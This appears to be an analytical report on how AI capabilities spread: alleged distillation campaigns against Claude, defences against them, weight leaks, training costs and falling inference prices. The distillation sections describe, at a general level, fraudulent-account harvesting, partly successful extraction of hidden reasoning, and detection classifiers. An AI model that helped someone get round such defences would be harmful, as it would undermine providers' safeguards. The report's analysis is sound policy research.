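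Lambert and Brand give another reason to doubt a larger saving. They think distillation mattered more when developers did most of their post-training by fine-tuning on good examples. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, and a large final run can include 20 to 40 million attempts at problems. Using a frontier model to grade every attempt would be expensive and slow training. CNAS, by contrast, lists grading among the main uses of distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. But the entire campaign Anthropic described involved about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the attempts in such a run.

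Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. According to Lambert, one of the best public collections of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a fairly old model. Researchers who replaced it with a stronger teacher have not reliably got better students, and nobody knows why. Lambert and Brand also note that anyone can distil the best Chinese models, since their weights are public. If distillation were enough to reach the frontier, many more companies would have caught up with those models.

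### The accusations against Chinese companies

American companies suspected large-scale distillation by 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The dispute became much more public in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to copy their models.

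Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to it.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

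Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a longer account published the same month, describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and links them to three generations of Qwen models. It also accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of passing their own users' conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

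The scale of these campaigns is easier to judge in tokens. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or very roughly 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table uses the low end of that per-exchange range for every campaign.

| Data | Exchanges or examples | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1's examples for smaller models | 800,000 | 4–6 billion |
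| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI's alleged use | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax's alleged use | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba's alleged use, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

CNAS argued that if the three companies Anthropic named in February had split the distilled data equally, each would have had far more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But the split was unequal, and by Anthropic's figures DeepSeek took less than it had used for R1. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) treats DeepSeek's small share as a sign that a company can build a very strong model without much distillation. This is a fair point, but Anthropic could count only the requests it detected on its own models, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models as well.

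The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reported. Reuters found documents in which the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none in which it tells companies to distil American models.

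Distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft under American law. Copyright doesn't cover text that a machine wrote without enough human involvement, and answers that any customer can buy are hard to call trade secrets. But opening accounts under false names to get around a ban may well be illegal. Sokhansanj accepted that the trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence of this in July. Anthropic reported in September that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had succeeded, so Sokhansanj's view on trade secrets may need revising.

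There is more dispute about how much the campaigns helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence that Chinese companies used Claude on a large scale seems strong, because Anthropic can see its own traffic and traced some accounts to named researchers at the labs. The evidence about how much this helped their models is much weaker. To measure it properly, someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS relies partly on the argument that competitive firms would not go to so much trouble without some benefit. That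 shows the data was worth more to them than it cost, but fraudulent accounts and resold access can be cheap, so the benefit could still be modest.

The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip sales to China, and it argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. Chinese companies would rather take credit for their own work. The technical evidence best fits the view that distillation was one factor among several. Distillation helps with fine-tuning, but it can't explain how a company trained a strong base model or ran reinforcement learning at scale.

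### Making distillation harder

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Broadly, Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It based the figure on early evidence from its own systems, so the figure excludes any harvesting those systems didn't detect.

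The reasoning matters because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, describes a test in which Anthropic trained students on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made the copy weaker, but it could still do much of the work.

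A reduction of 90 to 99% would also leave a large campaign with a lot of data. One the size of Alibaba's would still get between 15 and 150 billion tokens, several times what DeepSeek used to teach the small Qwen models. Distillers can also buy saved conversations from resellers or move to another company's model.

The measures cost Anthropic money and inconvenience some honest customers. According to 许, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* warns that some developers will have to change their software. Other providers may be slow to follow because they also earn money from distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects better detection to leave companies that depend on distillation in a weak position, according to Axios' *U.S.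 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would not need to train a student model, and could steal a model that the company had never sold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known confirmed cases of such theft, and the accusations described above concern outputs, not weights.

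Leaks are better documented. Meta's LLaMA leaked, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Axios reported that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. People who leak weights usually want others to have them, but a government or rival company that stole a frontier model would have good reason to hide the theft. Still, a company that can buy a model's answers has less need to risk stealing its weights.

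### What secrecy protects once a model is on sale

A lab that sells access to a model can hide its weights and most of what it knows about training. This forces rivals to repeat experiments and pay for their own training runs, which takes months even if they know what they are aiming for. But the lab can't hide what the model is able to do, and any answers that are useful to customers can also help train a rival's model.

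A lab can protect a model from distillation much better by not selling it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not buy. But within months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling hacking abilities from leading American models, while Z.ai credits further post-training. Both could be true, because a developer would use most distilled data in post-training.

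Anthropic's research also suggests that withholding a model gives only limited protection against rivals copying its most dangerous skills. It found that a model trained on exchanges with another model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those exchanges contain little about either subject, because it picks up the other model's general reasoning. If that is right, a lab that keeps its best hacking model private may still help rivals build their own by selling its ordinary models.

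## How much does the cost of building a model limit who can build one?

A rival that knows a leading lab's methods, or has trained on its models' answers, still has to pay for computing power. The largest known training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the research behind them costs several times more. These costs keep all but a few organisations from reaching a new level of ability first, but they have been much less effective at stopping companies with a tenth of the money from reaching it within a year.

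### The price of one training run

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The run took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and about as much electricity as 28,000 American homes use in a year.

Outsiders know less about the leading models of 2026, because their developers don't disclose how much compute they used. But past trends can be extrapolated to estimate the cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chips have recently delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year. As a result, training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a training run one year after Grok 4 would have cost $1.7 billion.

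No public estimate confirms a figure that high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run is estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Either the trend has slowed or the largest runs are missing from the public record. Companies may not always make the final training run bigger for each new model. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its yearly spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

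### The experiments behind it

Developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing bills when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of each bill went to the final runs of released models, using the size of those runs and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour. They already had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

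| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. Experiments are expensive because most ideas fail and developers have to test the promising ones on models of several sizes. Suppose one idea in ten works and each test uses 5% as much compute as the final training run. Finding ten improvements would then take a hundred tests and five times as much compute as the final run.

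If only ten of a hundred ideas worked, a follower that already knew which ten could skip the ninety failures. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their spending on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, and falls to about 12% if the final-run total excludes their training runs. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't show how much research a follower saves.

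The shares also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs crash or researchers stop to look for a bug, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the money.

Anthropic still spends most of its computing budget on research and development, even though its sales are growing fast. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Developers also have to pay research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study of frontier models.

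### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.576 million. When R1 came out in January 2025, shares in American chip companies fell sharply, partly because investors took that figure as a sign that frontier AI had become cheap.

The figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and covers only the final run. If that run took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the other three companies, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing in total. The total could easily have been higher, because those shares cover every model a company released over a year, and V3 was only one of DeepSeek's. A newcomer that wanted to own the hardware would need to buy 2,048 chips. These would cost about $66 million at the early 2025 price of $32,000 for an Nvidia H200, although DeepSeek used an older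 chip.

So nobody starting from nothing could have built V3 for $6 million. But even ten times that is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in the same year, and DeepSeek did build a strong model with it. This was possible partly because DeepSeek came later. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older, and a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach every month after someone first reaches it.

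### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. A developer invests a sum of money *i*. The price and speed of chips determine how much computing *b* the money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines how good a model, *p*, comes out of that computing:

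b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Each year, chips deliver more computing power per dollar and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls over time, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The number of developers working at a fixed scale should also grow. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ training operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 took, by early 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

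As training becomes more efficient, a fixed budget buys a more capable model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose one company spends $500 million on a training run and another spends $50 million. If efficiency quadruples in a year, the smaller company can train a model that would have cost $200 million a year earlier. But the larger one can train a model that would have cost $2 billion, a level nobody has reached before. The smaller company is now closer to the larger one's level of a year earlier, but the gap between them is still tenfold.

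Dangerous abilities are therefore likely to appear first at the companies that spend most and reach others later, which gives the first developer some time to warn people and build defences. Anthropic tried to use this time when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the maintainers of important software.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a huge budget can barely improve the result. Competition can increase the advantage, as in financial trading, where a slightly better model may earn most of the profit. Leaders can also pull further ahead by raising their spending faster than others or by keeping better methods to themselves.

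Pilz and colleagues treat compute as the main influence on a model's ability. This is reasonable on average, but it doesn't predict well how individual companies will do. For example, xAI paid for the largest training run known at the time but didn't take a lasting lead. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

### How long a smaller budget should delay a follower

The access effect can be turned into a number of months. Suppose a capability costs C when a developer first trains it, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. A developer with a budget of B can afford it when that cost has fallen to B, so:

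t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait 2.1 years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

The lower end looks more realistic. If better methods still halve the compute needed every eight months, they reduce it by a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49 for cheaper chips gives a g of about 4.2 and a delay of 19 months. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that a company matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later, which implies a g of just over 3.

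Yet the best open-weight models were only four to eight months behind the leading models in 2026. For a developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget to be only six months behind, efficiency would have to grow a hundredfold every year. An obvious explanation is that followers distill the leaders' models and copy their methods, and so avoid costs that the leaders had to pay.

Imitation probably explains some of the difference, but the calculation overstates that difference because it assumes the follower's budget stays fixed. Followers have also been spending more, and Epoch AI found that the compute used to train open-weight models had not fallen very far behind the frontier. If a follower's budget grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, as frontier training costs have, the delay becomes ln(C/B) / ln(3.5g).

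The tenfold gap is also in companies' total compute budgets, which pay for experiments and serving customers as well as training. A follower can put a larger share of its money into the final training run. If a leader's research budget is ten times a follower's, and they divide their budgets as OpenAI and MiniMax did, the leader spends only about four times as much on final runs.

| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Tenfold gap, fixed budget | Tenfold gap, growing budget | Fourfold gap, growing budget |
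|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 4.2 | 19 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

The delays in the last column are about the same as the measured lag of four to eight months, without counting any special saving from distillation. The measured lag starts when a closed model goes on sale, often months after its developer finished training it, so the delay since the capability first existed is longer.

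Imitation still matters, because the formula assumes a good deal of it. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, every developer has equal access to better methods. A follower that had to discover all of them alone would have a much lower g, and would wait longer than any figure in the table. The short lag is therefore good evidence that methods spread quickly between companies, but not of how much compute followers save by training on a leader's answers, since growing budgets and different ways of dividing them could produce the same lag.

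### The tenfold gap and export controls

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The median estimates were 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 and 2.5 million. OpenAI's capacity had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

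The tenfold gap is between Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, so the gap with either one alone is wider. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's, even though the Chinese figures cover slightly later periods. But both Chinese companies are start-ups, so these ratios can't be assumed to hold for Alibaba, which publishes some of its models and runs a large cloud business.

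A company can compete without building its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A newcomer needs enough credit to rent on the same scale. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so its owner will want to know that the tenant can pay for years.

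Leading labs can get that credit. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that slows the frontier labs. Chinese companies have less income to show lenders. The country's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

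Chinese companies also face a limit that money doesn't easily remove, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and China's own chips are behind. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed as the H100, but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so a large training run tends to get less work out of each one. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, export controls reduce the computing that a given investment buys. They also cap the total computing a company can buy, because they limit how many chips are for sale.

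In April 2026 Epoch AI expected export controls on chips, together with the enormous American build-out of computing capacity, to keep the compute gap between the United States and China from narrowing much for two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad weaken the controls, and better Chinese chips could eventually make them matter less.

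Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier showed no clear trend in 2026, but export controls on chips haven't necessarily failed. The lag might have been shorter without them, and chips that Chinese companies bought under looser rules keep working for years.

### Universities and public supercomputers

Universities have much smaller budgets than MiniMax or Z.ai. An academic team could train the protein program RoseTTAFold on 64 GPUs, but DeepSeek V3's final training run would take about five years on the same number of modern GPUs.

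Public computing programmes close part of this gap. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 GPUs. A project with the whole machine could repeat V3's training run in about three weeks, but Grok 4's would take roughly five years. No project is likely to get the whole machine for long, because public supercomputers serve many research groups at once.

A well-funded non-profit such as Ai2 can do more. At $2 an hour, all the GPU time it used for Olmo 3 would cost around $26 million, which is a lot for a research institute. That GPU time was still only about 5% of the hours used in Grok 4's final training run, and some of Ai2's hours were on slower chips.

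As training costs fall, the access effect will slowly bring today's frontier within a university's reach. With efficiency growing 4.2-fold a year, a group with $5 million for one training run could repeat Grok 4's training a little over three years after xAI did it. Universities can get a strong model much sooner by downloading one. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index eight months after GPT-5 came out. Academics who want to study or adapt a strong model therefore depend much more on companies' willingness to publish weights than on the falling cost of training.

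Published weights don't help as much with research into training itself. An academic can invent a better method and test it on a small model, but often can't afford to find out whether it still works on a large one.

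## What does it cost to use a capable model?

Everyone who uses a model pays for inference, directly or through a subscription, whereas few organisations will ever pay for a frontier training run. The price of a given level of ability has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. The newest models have still tended to cost more to run than the ones they replaced, largely because they write much more text while working on a problem. How far money restricts access therefore depends on whether someone needs the best model today or can wait until a cheaper one does the same work.

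### The bill for one job

API customers pay one price for the tokens they send (input) and a higher one, usually about five times as much, for the tokens the model writes (output). When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a million input tokens cost $10 and a million output tokens cost $50. A job with 10 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens would have cost $350, with $100 for input and $250 for output. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the newest version at $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. The same job would then have cost $280 on either model.

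*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price changes of summer and autumn 2026, with dates. The table shows what the same job would cost on other models, based on those prices and the companies' own.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input/output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 / $50 | $350 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $280 |
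| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5 / $30 | $200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 / $20 | $140 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | $2 / $10 | $70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | $1 / $6 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | April 2026 | $0.14 / $0.28 | $2.80 |

A weaker model may fail at the task, and equally good models can use very different numbers of tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task, although both had the same list prices for input and output. The cost also depends on how long users choose to have a model work on each problem. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per task at its lowest setting and $6.24 at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

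An agent's user pays for the same text many times, because the agent works through a task in many steps and the software sends the whole conversation so far back to the model at each one. The provider can save its earlier work on that text, which is called caching, and charge less for it. Anthropic charged $1 per million cached tokens for Fable 5 and cut this to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 in September. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96 to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure, and that the cut therefore made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use.

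That estimate of the saving is too high if the percentages describe tokens rather than dollars. Suppose an agent reads 97 million cached tokens and 2 million new input tokens, and writes 1 million. Ignoring the fee for saving text to the cache, its bill would be $167 with Fable 5, $94 with Fable 5.1 and $75 with Fable 5.2. The September cut would have saved it 44%. From June to November its bill would have fallen by 55%, while the advertised price of new input and output fell by only 20%.

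### Measuring the price of the same ability

A list price can't show whether AI is getting cheaper, because the model behind it keeps changing. One solution is to fix a test score and measure the least someone can spend to reach it. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, writes s(x) for the score a model gets when someone spends x dollars running it, and defines the cost of a target score as the smallest x for which s(x) reaches the target, if any amount does.

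Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, applied this approach to GPQA Diamond (science), AIME (mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They counted each price change as a separate observation, which gave them 138 observations from 93 models on GPQA but only 21 from 19 models on SWE-bench.

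They fitted this equation to each test:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

The price is the cost of running the whole test once, t is the time in years, and ε is the part of the price the equation doesn't explain. The logit of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Because the equation controls for the score, β₂ gives the yearly change in the price of the same performance. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

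The main results leave out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
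| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software results are compatible with no fall at all. The other two tests give good evidence of a steep fall, and the usual summary of five- to tenfold a year fits them reasonably well. Rates vary widely around that average. On GPQA, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

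An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell by up to a thousandfold a year. It compared prices per token, which makes newer models look cheaper than they are because many of them generate more tokens per answer. It also covered 2023, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast.

### Better methods, cheaper chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of the fall. Anyone with the hardware can offer an open-weight model to customers, so hosts have little room to charge much more than their costs. When the price of open-weight performance falls, the likely reasons are better methods and cheaper chips. Chips alone reduce the cost of a fixed amount of computing by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight figure for GPQA by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for better methods. The faster fall among all models then gives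 a rough figure for competition:

5.3 ≈ 3.2 (methods) × 1.43 (chips) × 1.15 (competition)

On AIME, the same calculation gives 3.3 for methods and 2.5 for competition. The estimates for methods are close on the two tests. The estimate for competition is what remains after accounting for the other two factors, and it would be too low if companies hosting open-weight models had also been cutting their profits.

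Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided the causes differently and found that chips contributed almost nothing. The analysis uses 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and attributes nearly all of the price drop to a leftover category, which includes anything it didn't measure. Both studies found that better methods mattered much more than cheaper chips, but their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the exact split.

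Du also found that prices began to fall faster around May 2024. DeepSeek had just entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o performed similarly to GPT-4 for $5 instead of $30. Competition can suddenly lower the price of a new ability. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and a few months later DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1.

### Why the newest models cost more to run

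Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each test, which rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Each test had only five to seven record-setting models, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its speed.

The rise in the cost of record performance is compatible with falling inference prices. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Models have become larger, and reasoning models may write many thousands of tokens before they answer.

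Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, when the cost of running the test is held constant, the yearly gain drops by about half on GPQA and by about a fifth on the software and mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it can make a model better at programming and mathematics without making each answer more expensive.

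List prices for the top models show no such rise. Du found that the price of cheap models halved about every 13 months and that of mid-priced models about every 19 months, while the price of expensive models followed no clear trend. But Du counted a model as expensive only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price fell below that would have left the group, which limited how far the group's average could fall.

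### Does access depend on wealth?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that using more computation to run models (inference) could change who benefits from AI. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so a developer can spread that cost over millions of customers, but each answer adds its own inference cost. If developers improve their models mainly by letting them work longer on each answer, users have to pay for the improvement with every question.

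Ord expected this to end a period in which about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of AI. He borrowed Andy Warhol's remark that a president and a poor man drink the same Coca-Cola, since no amount of money buys a better one. With reasoning models, paying more does buy a better answer, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

The same reasoning led Ord to expect open-weight models to matter less. If most of a model's ability comes from long, expensive reasoning that every user has to pay for, a free download is worth less to a hospital or a criminal, and stolen weights would be worth less too. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference as equal to about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, so a user who can afford 100 times more inference gets roughly the benefit of 25 times more pre-training.

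Ord described one possible future. Developers could instead use the extra inference during training, by having a model reason at length and then teaching a new model to reach the same answers directly. The developer would then pay most of the cost once, and the argument about wealth would be much weaker.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to a later post in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning works mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. It accepted that the newest abilities can be expensive to use, but argued that they don't stay expensive. Developers train smaller models to do what larger ones did, find ways to run them with less computing, and teach them to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath mathematics problems, and in December GPT-5.2 needed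 about 5 million for the same score. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI gave the example of an AI that can rebuild a complicated piece of economic software perfectly, but at first only for $50,000.

| Yearly fall in price | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
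| Fivefold | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Someone with $500 would wait two years at the faster rate and nearly three at the slower one. Epoch AI also gave reasons the fall in price might slow. A model may need some minimum size to handle varied tasks, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on a larger model's answers also tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so the real price of an ability may be falling more slowly than test scores suggest.

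Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because each ability can get cheaper while people on small budgets fall further behind. Suppose the price of an ability falls by a factor of f each year after its launch, and each year's best model costs r times as much to run as the previous year's. For someone on a fixed budget, the wait for the latest ability then grows by ln(r) / ln(f) years every year. With the mildest figures from Gundlach and colleagues, a threefold rise and a tenfold fall, the wait grows by about six months a year. With an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall, it grows by nearly two years. The dispute therefore depends on whether the cost of running the best models keeps rising.

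### Prices and spending in 2026

In 2026, prices mostly moved as Epoch AI expected. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, at 40% of the price for new input and output, and Anthropic reports that it scored higher on nearly every test the company ran on both. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Woolf, who used both, thought they performed about equally well. The price of OpenAI's cheap Luna models fell more than 90% in three months.

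Efficiency and competition both helped lower prices. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less compute to run than the model before it. OpenAI also credited efficiency when it cut Luna's price by 80% in July, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes increasing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart shows that Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

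The price of the best models didn't rise as Ord's argument would suggest. Fable's list price fell, and Astra matched Fable 5.1 while costing much less per task. But this covers only six months, and the most a customer can usefully spend has probably gone up. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. A company that can pay for all of them may get a result that a customer with one agent can't.

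Customers can also pay for speed. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for its fastest GPT-6.2 Astra service, and plans to raise this to six times the standard price in March 2027. Customers who can wait eight hours for an answer pay 40% less than the standard price.

The average price businesses pay has fallen too. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two measures from October. One, from the data company Silicon Data, had fallen 54% since late May, to less than $1 per million tokens, and the other, from the spending-management company Ramp, had fallen 48% since late February. At those rates, prices would fall about sevenfold a year on the first measure and less than threefold on the second. Both declines are measured from a peak, which exaggerates the trend. The measures also fall when customers switch to weaker models or agents use more cached text, so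 neither tracks the price of a fixed level of ability.

Ramp's other data, which cover card and bill payments by more than 70,000 American businesses (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), show how unequal AI spending is. In July, the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI, the top 10% spent $650 and the top 1% spent $7,400, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The top 1% therefore spent about 600 times as much per employee as the median business.

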